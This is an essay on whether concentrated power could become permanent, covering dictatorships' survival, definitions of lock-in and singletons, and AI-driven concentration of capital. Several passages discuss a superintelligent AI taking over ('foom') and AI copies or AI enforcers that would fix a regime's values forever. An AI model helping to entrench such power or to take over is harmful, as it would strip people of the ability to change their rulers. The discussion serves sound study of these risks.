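The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession matters much more than the survival figures suggest. In a post on Econlib (2005), and later in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he asked whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. He attributes the main changes in the Soviet Union and China to new leaders. After Mao's death, for example, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

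Caplan argues that a totalitarian state can last only if each new leader still believes in it. But as long as freer countries exist, future leaders have to learn about them to keep up, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system.

The futurist Anders Sandberg, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer than the current average of roughly twelve. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies a ruler's risk of losing power at any given time. He then calculated what would happen if age stopped adding to the risk. It made little difference because most dictators fall to the people around them before they are old.

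These findings are compatible because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measure whether the same group stays in power, while Caplan is interested in what it does with that power. The Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power for the fifty years since Mao died, so his death counts as a case of regime survival, although it changed the lives of hundreds of millions of people.

A five-year limit also misses slower effects. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and their colleagues then chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. His reforms helped end the regime in December 1991, more than six years after the last death.

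Sandberg's average can also hide a few extreme cases. Suppose that 95 out of 100 dictators fall after ten years and the other five die in office after forty. The average is 11.5 years. If those five stopped ageing and ruled for 120 years instead, the average would rise to only 15.5.

His calculation also assumes that everyone else would behave as they do now. Magaloni's theory is that senior colleagues stay loyal partly because they hope to succeed the ruler. If he were immortal, they would have more reason to plot against him. He could avoid this by handing over the job regularly, as Mexico's presidents did, but then he would no longer be ruler for life.

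### How often rulers defeat themselves

Many dictatorships have ended because their rulers made mistakes. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800. It counted a decision as a mistake if the ruler had a better option, usually one that gave the regime a better chance of survival. Mistakes probably contributed to an average of 74 per cent of episodes, with a range of 67 to 85 per cent depending on how democratisation is defined. In another 23 per cent, rulers seem to have chosen reform deliberately. Only 3 per cent of episodes followed the overthrow of a ruler who had made no clear mistake.

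| Mistake | Share of democratisations |
|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security forces | 26% |
| Repression that strengthened the opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy, such as a lost war | 17% |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that might have calmed unrest | 13% |
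| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% |
| Concessions that went too far | 10% |
| Trusting a secret reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because half of the episodes involved at least two mistakes. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, was so sure of winning a referendum in 1988 that his team tried to make fraud impossible, but he lost. In Guatemala in 1944, government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator. Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him and preserve the Spanish dictatorship, but Juan Carlos helped to dismantle it.

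Hindsight probably inflates these figures, since nearly any fallen ruler seems to have used either too much force or too little. A second researcher coded fourteen of the episodes and also found mistakes in twelve, but worked from the same sources and knew how each episode ended.

Treisman studied only countries that democratised, so we can't use his figures to estimate how often dictators make mistakes and survive. Kim Il Sung, for example, invaded South Korea in 1950, needed China to rescue him, and still ruled for another four decades. Treisman makes no general causal claim, but his evidence suggests that a permanent regime would have to avoid serious mistakes forever or be strong enough to survive them.

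### Regimes born in revolution

Some regimes have survived enormous mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people from 1959 to 1961, but his party stayed in power. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way argue that regimes born in violent social revolution, such as those of China, Cuba and Iran, last unusually long because of the wars they provoke.

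Revolutionaries who seize land, attack churches or threaten neighbouring states make powerful enemies, who often fight back. The resulting war can destroy the new regime, as Vietnam's invasion destroyed Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government. If the revolutionaries win, they usually have a united leadership and an army they built themselves. They have also destroyed most of the groups that could organise opposition.

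Part of this durability may come from selection, because a war eliminates the weakest revolutionary regimes early. The advantage can also fade as the founders die. By 1991 nobody in the Soviet leadership had fought in the revolution. Hardliners attempted a coup that August to save the system, but gave up after three days.

### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case for the view that every dictatorship eventually falls. The Soviet Union installed Kim Il Sung, so his regime did not begin with a home-grown revolution, but the Korean War gave it many of the strengths of regimes that did. His family has so far blocked every way of removing it from power.

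- **Elections.** Voters normally get one approved candidate for each seat in parliament.
- **Coups.** Rival security agencies watch the officers and one another. Kim Il Sung purged colleagues who challenged him in 1956, and his grandson Kim Jong Un had his own uncle executed in 2013.
- **Uprisings.** The state bans independent organisations, restricts travel and punishes the relatives of dissidents. No nationwide revolt broke out even during the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least several hundred thousand people.
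- **Invasion.** China's protection, artillery within range of Seoul and now nuclear weapons have deterred attack.
- **Death.** Kim Il Sung groomed his son Kim Jong Il for about two decades before dying in 1994. Kim Jong Il died of heart failure in 2011, the year in which uprisings ousted four long-serving Arab rulers, as KCUR's *2011 Has Been A Rough Year For Dictators* (2011) noted. Kim Jong Un, then in his late twenties, took over without visible resistance.

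The regime's 78 years in power are consistent with either permanence or a small annual risk of collapse. The table is based on a risk that stays constant from year to year.

| Risk of ending each year | Chance of lasting 78 years | Chance of lasting another 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 2% | 21% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 46% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 37% |
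| None | 100% | 100% |

A regime with a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse has nearly an even chance of reaching North Korea's present age but almost no chance of lasting another thousand years. Even a 5 per cent risk is hard to rule out. North Korea attracts attention because it survived, and we would expect about two in 100 regimes with that risk to last this long.

The barriers also depend on things that could change. China might withdraw its support, a future heir might be incompetent or want reform, and the security agencies might split over who should rule next. North Korea's rulers may face little danger this year, but nobody has shown that their power is irreversible over a century.

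### Human enforcers and foreign rivals

Every regime in these datasets had mortal rulers and needed people to carry out its orders. Many fell because a ruler died or subordinates disobeyed. Franco's dictatorship ended soon after his death, and the Soviet coup of 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Past rates of collapse are therefore poor evidence about a regime that had neither weakness.

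Other regimes fell without widespread disobedience. Most German soldiers and police obeyed Hitler's government until the last weeks of the war, but his "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, as Econlib points out, because foreign armies destroyed it. A ruler with perfectly loyal forces could still lose to a stronger state. Caplan's dilemma about successors also requires other countries for them to learn about.

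*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from 80,000 Hours, warns that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons may soon let a totalitarian state last indefinitely. Every past regime has had foreign rivals, ageing rulers or human enforcers, so the historical record cannot confirm or refute that warning.

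## What do lock-in, singleton and value lock-in mean?

Writers who worry about permanent power often call it "lock-in", and many of them expect it to come from a "singleton". The two terms mean different things, and lock-in has several definitions, so the same case can meet one definition but not another. Claims about both are based on argument, not on the historical record.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

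In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It must also control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

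A singleton can take forms other than a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could count as a singleton if everyone followed it and found it worthwhile to enforce it on others. A singleton's inhabitants, or representatives they elect, might decide its goals.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human groups have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. He also saw advantages in a singleton, since it could stop arms races. But if a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Where there are many states, a badly governed one may lose a war or lose its people to emigration, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere.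 None of this would help people living under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

One group might create a singleton by getting so far ahead in AI or nanotechnology that it could stop everyone else from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A group can have this advantage without using it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom suggests it might have been able to use this monopoly to create a singleton by threatening or attacking any country that began a nuclear programme, but it did not do so. Countries could also form a singleton by treaty, even if none of them could conquer the rest.

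### Three ways to define lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord made lock-in part of his account of existential catastrophes, which are events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts them by what gets locked in. It could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides these dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them:

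- In an undesired dystopia, people do not want the world they have, but they cannot coordinate to change it. For example, competition might force every country to work its people harder and harder, because any country that stopped would fall behind.
- In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else. EA Forum's *Dystopia* suggests North Korea as a real example, though only of a local one.
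- In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have but are badly mistaken about it. They might never recognise some great injustice that their society commits.

Only an enforced dystopia necessarily involves concentrated power.

The physicist Jess Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, argued that sufficiently capable machines would make it technically possible to permanently fix the values that guide the future. The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, last for an extremely long time. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). His historical example is China, where many schools of philosophy competed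 before the culture became more rigid.

Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman examined the definitions more closely in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, first posted in 2022). They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their paper and related works define lock-in in three ways.

- **By ability.** Lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". The wording is Ord's. Similarly, EA Forum's *Value lock-in* applies the term when the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".
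- **By persistence.** A state of society is locked in if it "persists over time with high probability". MacAskill considers this version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and his own 2022 definition is close to it.
- **By reduced uncertainty.** A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if it was notably uncertain before then how the feature would turn out, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. This is the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman adopt.

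They define global value lock-in in the same way. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of a wide range of values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower range, and very probably none will ever adopt values outside it. They still count it as lock-in if it ends before the civilisation does, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

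The probabilities in these definitions are a hypothetical observer's forecasts, not anyone's actual beliefs. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an observer who has seen millions of civilisations like ours develop but still cannot predict things like the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Without this condition, a historian could lock in the future just by learning something that made them less uncertain about it.

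An event can easily count as lock-in under one definition but not another. Suppose the observer gives each of five ideologies a 20 per cent chance of eventually guiding the world. A war then wipes out three of them and leaves the other two with a 50 per cent chance each. The war was a lock-in event under the reduced-uncertainty definition, because the possible outcomes fell from five to two, but neither surviving ideology is locked in yet under the persistence definition.

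### Objections to the definitions

Finnveden and colleagues reject the definition by ability because it requires deciding whose abilities count and which options they have. This is especially difficult when someone has created beings that do not want certain changes. For example, a law might be enforced by AI judges that have the authority to repeal it but were built never to want to. The judges could change the law in one sense, but everyone else would be right to treat it as fixed.

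They also admit a flaw in their definition. A ruler might rashly impose his current best guess about how society should work. A thoughtful society might debate its values for centuries and become very unlikely to change its mind, while remaining open to doing so. Both count as lock-in because the outcome has become predictable, but most people would find the ruler's decision much more worrying.

MacAskill's 2025 essay defends trying to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as trying to prevent extinction. A common objection is that, apart from extinction, the effects of what we do now will "wash out" over time, so longtermists, who regard improving the very distant future as a moral priority, should concentrate on preventing extinction. To answer this, MacAskill needs to show that other effects can last too. He finds "lock-in" an awkward word for this because it suggests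 a state that nobody can escape, and some of the cases that worry him most involve powerful people who could change society but never will.

He also finds persistence hard to define. If we are too generous about what counts as the same state, we will include things that are not lock-in, but if we are too strict, we will exclude a society stuck forever in a cycle of booms and busts, because it keeps changing. A definition based on persistence also misses events that shape the future without fixing it in one state. For example, it might matter enormously whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after the development of superintelligence, even if the dominant country's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

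MacAskill regards the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* as the best available, but he points out that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no exact meaning. Lock-in then differs only in degree from any other case where early events shape later ones. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which he applies to effects that meet three conditions:

1. They could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
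2. They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that is long.
3. They predictably change how valuable we should expect the future to be.

He estimates, based on personal judgement, that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

His term doesn't imply a sharp line where there isn't one, but anyone who wants to date a point of no return still has to choose a threshold.

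### A dictator, a democracy and a rivalry

Three imaginary cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a world dictator could step down but never will. In the second, a democratic world government will hold real elections indefinitely, and voters can still change its course. In the third, two rival powers can each defend themselves forever, but neither can defeat the other.

| Case | By ability | By persistence | By reduced uncertainty |
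| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World dictator | Not locked in for the dictator, but locked in for everyone else | His rule is locked in | His rule is locked in, if other outcomes were likely before he took power |
| Democratic world government | Its policies are not locked in | Elections are locked in, but policies need not be | Elections are locked in, and policies are too if voters become predictable enough |
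| Unending rivalry | Neither side can end it alone, but both together could | The division of the world is locked in | The division is locked in, but each side's values may still be uncertain |

MacAskill thinks the definition by ability handles the case of a dictator badly. He notes that a dictator might later give up power or reconsider his values, so a world dictatorship does not necessarily settle the future. However, he doubts that many dictators would do so, since a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. He also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. If we are certain that a dictator will never step down, the persistence and reduced-uncertainty definitions both treat his rule as locked in, which seems right.

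The definition by ability gives a better result for the democracy. Suppose that after a thousand years of free debate there is only a tiny chance that voters will ever abandon the government's main policies. Those policies count as locked in under the other two definitions, although voters could still reverse them at the next election. That ability matters a great deal to anyone worried about concentrated power.

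Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Its designers would have to decide whether voters may abolish voting. Popper said no majority should have that right, but enforcing that rule forever would itself be a lock-in.

A rivalry can be permanent without anyone ruling the world. MacAskill describes how this could happen if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems. Whoever first settled a system could then keep it forever. Each side could still change its government, through elections or coups, and its values, so fixed borders alone would not produce global value lock-in.

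### How the terms fit the three grades

The grades of reversibility describe how other people could remove a particular set of power-holders. Lock-in is about a feature of the future, whether or not anyone controls it, so a grade and a claim about lock-in can both apply to the same situation.

| Situation | Grade of the rulers' power | Is anything locked in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elected world government, with elections secure for millions of years | Reversible by ordinary politics | The elections, but not the people who win them |
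| One country's dictator, whom nobody can remove in his subjects' lifetimes | Irreversible over a lifetime | Not on that evidence |
| World dictator, secure for millions of years | Irreversible | His rule |
| Human extinction | None, because nobody holds power | The absence of humans |

A singleton has no rival states that could conquer it, except possibly alien ones, but people inside it may still be able to remove its leaders. The president of a democratic world republic could lose an election, and a world dictator's own generals could overthrow him. Such events may replace the leaders without ending the world order, just as Stalin's death left the Soviet regime in place, so they need not conflict with Bostrom's requirement that a singleton can prevent internal threats.

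A civil war that split the world into independent states would end the order itself. A world government that could not prevent such a war would not strictly be a singleton, though people might call it one. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and he made this depend on surveillance, mind control and other technologies that could prevent internal challenges. A singleton might lose its ability to suppress threats, so "singleton" doesn't mean "irreversible", even for the world order as a whole.

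Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups setting off to colonise space in different directions, after which nobody could ever coordinate them again. Ord's undesired dystopia might have no ruler either. There would be nobody to vote out or overthrow, so the grades would not apply.

The biggest mismatch is over how long power must last. Power can be irreversible for everyone now alive without meeting the longtermist standard for lock-in. Suppose a regime has a 0.01 per cent chance of falling each year. Someone who is born under it and lives for eighty years has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing it end, yet the regime's chance of lasting a million years is effectively zero. To have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would need an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, which is more than a hundred times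 lower.

Evidence against lock-in may be little comfort to the people affected. Even if someone proved that no government could last a million years, a dictatorship might still last for ten thousand.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's book conflates two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition gradually favours whichever values help their holders survive and spread, until those values become the most common and stop changing.

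Hanson doubts that immortality would produce a takeover, because he can easily imagine a world of competing immortals. He also doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. Nations, cities and clubs can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software does not die, but programmers keep changing it and it gradually stops working properly. Hanson thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that might produce a permanent takeover is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario.

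His examples show that an institution can last without keeping its original values. But a nation's people die, and their children do not inherit their exact opinions. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution run by AI systems. Unlike any nation or club so far, it could store exact copies of its original decision-makers and consult them later.

Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no arguments that rule out every possible source of change in an AI system's values. They are most confident that stability is possible for a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth and is willing to give up economic growth and new technology. A society that lasts for a trillion years would probably have to leave Earth and might meet aliens. They put the probability that a stable society could last that long at 20 per cent or more.

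MacAskill's later essay also describes routes to lock-in that do not depend on a single AI suddenly overtaking everyone. A country could first entrench its own system and later dominate the world, or rival countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. These replies weaken Hanson's claim that lock-in requires foom, but they do not show that any of the alternatives is likely.

Hanson adds that "forever" is the wrong word, because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. His objection to the word is fair, but a billion years is well beyond the standard of millions of years in *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues also name alien civilisations as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable society.

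To prevent lock-in, MacAskill wants humanity to keep its options open during a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's most practical objection is that any central power strong enough to enforce these measures might cause the lock-in they were supposed to prevent. He thinks competition may eventually make values converge, but expects central regulation would make them converge much faster.

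MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in a passage that Hanson quotes. He calls it the "lock-in paradox", because we may need to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. He wants free speech and political diversity to be among the things protected. But a government that can prevent every dangerous concentration of power is itself one, and in describing his ideal, MacAskill does not explain who could remove such a government.

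### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it, only Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-in* appeared the following year and supplied much of what he thought was missing.

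Karnofsky lists several things that have stopped past rulers from keeping their societies unchanged. Rulers die, new generations replace old ones, governments cannot monitor everything, and natural events such as changes in climate disrupt rulers' plans. Many governments also want to keep improving things. He thinks advanced technology could remove or weaken all of these obstacles. However, it would not obviously end competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from outside.

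He raises three possibilities for how that competition might end anyway. The first country to develop sufficiently advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, even if it is only a few months ahead. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy and leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continues, the future could be predictable, because the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings might end up populating most of the galaxy, whatever anyone wanted. This resembles the competitive process that Hanson describes, and it would be lock-in under the reduced-uncertainty definition even though no government had chosen it. Karnofsky contrasts this outcome with a world where governments lock in whatever they like, and with "true dynamism", in which the future stays open,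 perhaps because people deliberately keep it so.

Karnofsky thinks most of his argument holds without lock-in, because this century might still be our last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. This is a reason to care about advanced AI even if nothing it creates is permanent.

### Is lock-in bound to happen eventually?

Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* both suggest that lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because a society that rejects it keeps getting new chances to choose it, while a society that chooses it may never be able to reverse the decision. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1 per cent each year, the probability of entering one would be about 63 per cent within a thousand years and more than 99 per cent within five thousand.

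The calculation depends on the annual risk staying the same. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent but halved every century, the chance of lock-in ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if permanent states that once seemed fairly likely have become permanently unlikely, society has already become stable in at least one respect.

That follows from their definition, but it makes "lock-in will probably happen" a much less alarming prediction, because it could come true either if a dictator took over the world or if people found a lasting way to prevent that.

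Schliesser objects that the argument depends on political conditions that may never exist. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser thinks it is utopian to expect such an agreement, particularly under the stress of climate change. He also complains that MacAskill never offers a way to measure how malleable a society is and pays too little attention to the institutions that keep values diverse. The Chinese philosophers in MacAskill's example wrote in a period of many rival states, and Schliesser thinks the absence of an empire helped them disagree.

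Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely, so their claim can be true even if the great powers never agree. But Schliesser is right that we can learn little about the risk from feasibility alone. Conquest could also unite the world under one authority, and Schliesser himself observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest.

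## Is it the ruler, the values or the ownership of resources that cannot be changed?

Someone who says that power has become permanent may mean that nobody can remove the ruler, that nobody can change the values by which the ruler governs, or that nobody can take property from those who own most of it. Historically, the ruler, the values and the ownership of property have each sometimes changed while the other two stayed the same.

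### Changing one and leaving the others

The Soviet Union replaced its rulers several times without giving up its main doctrines. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 and released large numbers of prisoners, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, the state kept the factories, and peasants stayed on collective farms. All three arrangements survived Khrushchev's removal in 1964. The party's legal monopoly ended only in March 1990, when the legislature amended the constitution.

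In China, the Communist Party stayed in power while changing its economic doctrine. Between 1978 and about 1984, most farming families went from labouring in communes to working their own plots, and in 2004 China amended its constitution to include protection for private property. But Deng Xiaoping announced in March 1979 that the party's leadership was not open to question. That month, police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had put up a wall poster calling for democracy.

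Ruling families can also keep their property after they lose power. Germans got rid of all their monarchs in November 1918, but the former ruling families still claimed castles, forests and art collections. In 1926 left-wing parties forced a referendum on taking this property without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted in favour and fewer than 600,000 against, but the proposal failed because it needed the support of half of all eligible voters.

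| What people want to change | Usual remedy | A success | What it left in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler | Removal from office | Khrushchev's removal, 1964 | One-party rule and state ownership |
| Values or doctrine | Amendment, persuasion or a new generation | China's market reforms after 1978 | The party's monopoly on power |
| Ownership | Tax, redistribution or expropriation | Mexico's seizure of foreign oil companies, 1938 | The ruling party, until 2000 |

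### How long family advantages last

In 1427 the Republic of Florence was short of money after long wars with Milan, so it surveyed every household's property for a new tax. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) uses this survey to find out whether families that were rich then are still rich. Lacking family trees that cover six centuries, it relies on surnames. It estimates how much people with each surname typically earned and owned in 1427, and compares this with the 2011 tax records of Florentines with the same surname. It matches about 800 surnames, which cover 52,000 present-day taxpayers.

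Barone and Mocetti found that a small advantage remained. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. For real wealth, such as houses and land, the gap was about 12 per cent. They also reshuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a link as strong.

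Their estimates imply that the richer families in these comparisons earned three or four times as much as the poorer ones in 1427 and owned dozens of times as much. Florence has since been a duchy, part of a kingdom, part of a fascist state and part of a democracy. Over those six centuries the old advantage nearly disappeared, but none of these changes wiped it out completely.

People with the same surname may not be related, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is. The study leaves out families that died out or left the city. It also measures average status, so it doesn't show that any family kept a particular house or piece of land.

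China is a harder test, because its Communist rulers set out to destroy the old elite. They took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 disrupted the schools and universities through which the children of these families might have regained their position. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) combines archival records with modern census and survey data to study what happened to the families. The revolutions made people more equal in the short run, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling.

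The families did not get their land back, so ownership did not survive. Alesina and his colleagues attribute the recovery to ties among relatives and to skills and values that parents passed on, all of which are hard to expropriate. The remedies proposed in an interview about *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* are accessible education and regulation to limit rent extraction, which means making money from a protected position without producing anything extra.

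### Designed successors and self-modification

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any particular person or regime. A dictator's death changes little if his successor wants the same things.

So far, no ruler has been able to guarantee that his successors will keep his values. Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him, and Juan Carlos helped make Spain a democracy. MacAskill expects AI to remove this uncertainty. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

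The subjects of such a regime might sincerely support it because they were designed to. MacAskill points out that a dictator who knew his citizens would never rebel would not need to spy on them. An outside observer might then see free movement, little policing and overwhelming approval, and conclude that the ruler was simply popular.

Values could also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If British parents in 1700 had been able to pass on their exact moral views to their children, the later campaign against the slave trade might have found few supporters, even though no parent would have intended to block it.

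People might also fix their own values. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind. A political extremist might do the same to prove his loyalty, and others might follow under social pressure. Some preferences would last because they include a desire to keep them. Someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep wanting it, has no reason to reverse the choice later.

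Persuasion, amendment and generational change would not alter values of this kind. However, a technology that can set a mind's preferences could presumably also reset them, so whoever controls the equipment might easily change values that the person holding them could not.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could fix values so precisely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that stays fixed while the rest of the system changes. He notes that people change their values over a lifetime. MacAskill's cases depend on a much better understanding of minds than anyone has now, and we have no historical record from which to judge whether a designed value would survive a thousand years of new situations.

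### If capital can replace labour

Fixing values would take deliberate design, but ownership might become fixed through ordinary saving and investment. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* started a long debate about this around New Year 2026. It revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless something like a major war, a spendthrift heir or strong redistribution interrupts it.

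Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as machines and buildings. If owners buy more hammers but the number of workers stays the same, each hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Accumulating capital has therefore tended to raise wages and reduce other owners' returns. Capital's share of national income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

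Machines that could do every job would end this correction. New robots would not need new workers, so they would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 per cent. Incomes would then be about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and appears to be well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

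Inequality would keep rising if the richest people also saved more or earned higher returns. They already have access to investments that others lack. Private companies, which most small investors cannot buy into, have grown from 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 per cent. Today a poor person can still found a company and overtake people with old fortunes, but this will no longer be possible once machines found companies. Anyone who then spent a fortune would have almost no way to earn it back.

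A small difference in growth is enough to produce extreme concentration. Suppose a group owns a share s of all wealth, its wealth grows at a rate a each year, and everyone else's grows at a rate b. After t years, the group's share is

s(1 + a)ᵗ / [s(1 + a)ᵗ + (1 − s)(1 + b)ᵗ]

In the table, the group starts at 10 per cent, and growth is 7 per cent a year for the group and 5 per cent for everyone else.

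| Years | The group's share of all wealth | Everyone else's wealth, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | Same |
| 50 | 22% | 11 times |
| 100 | 42% | 130 times |
| 200 | 83% | 17,000 times |
| 300 | 97% | 2.3 million times |

The example assumes that nobody saves out of wages and that no war or tax interferes for three centuries. A yearly tax of about 1.9 per cent on the group's wealth would stop its share from growing, even if the government wasted the revenue. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital of this general kind, particularly on large inheritances.

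### Replies from economists

The main objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) is that capital's share could rise a long way without reaching 100 per cent. It would reach 100 per cent only if people had no comparative advantage at any task or if capital grew forever. Capital can keep growing only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, machines must keep earning 33 per cent a year however many there are. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

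This argument is a strong reply to the prediction that labour's share will vanish, but a weaker reply to the worry about permanent ownership, since a capital share of 80 per cent would still make it very hard for people living on wages to catch up. Albrecht treats inequality as a split between workers and owners, and his basic model gives all savers the same patience, so it leaves out the differences among owners that produce the results in the table above.

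Another possibility is that people will keep paying for human work for its own sake. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, discusses goods such as concerts, where human performers are part of what the audience wants. If rich people spent much of their money on such things, wages might keep a substantial share of income even after robots could play just as well. Trammell now says the assumption of full automation, which he and Patel had taken at face value, needs questioning. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that David Ricardo also changed his mind about machines, dismissing fears for workers in 1819 but reversing his view by 1821.

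Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. Savers who require a 3 per cent return after tax will save less until returns rise enough to cover the tax. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume it instead of investing it.

Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but consider it worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, adds that the government can give the revenue to workers, and that in an economy that rich, a very small tax would let everyone live well. Albrecht's warning seems most important during the transition, while most people still depend on wages.

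Zvi also asks why anyone should mind if other people own galaxies, provided that he and his family are healthy and a thousand times richer than now. The last column of the table partly supports him, because everyone becomes enormously richer. The better reason to worry, which Zvi accepts, is that wealth can turn into political power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not tilt elections, buy pardons or take over the news media, but no longer feels able to say so.

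### Would anyone respect the property?

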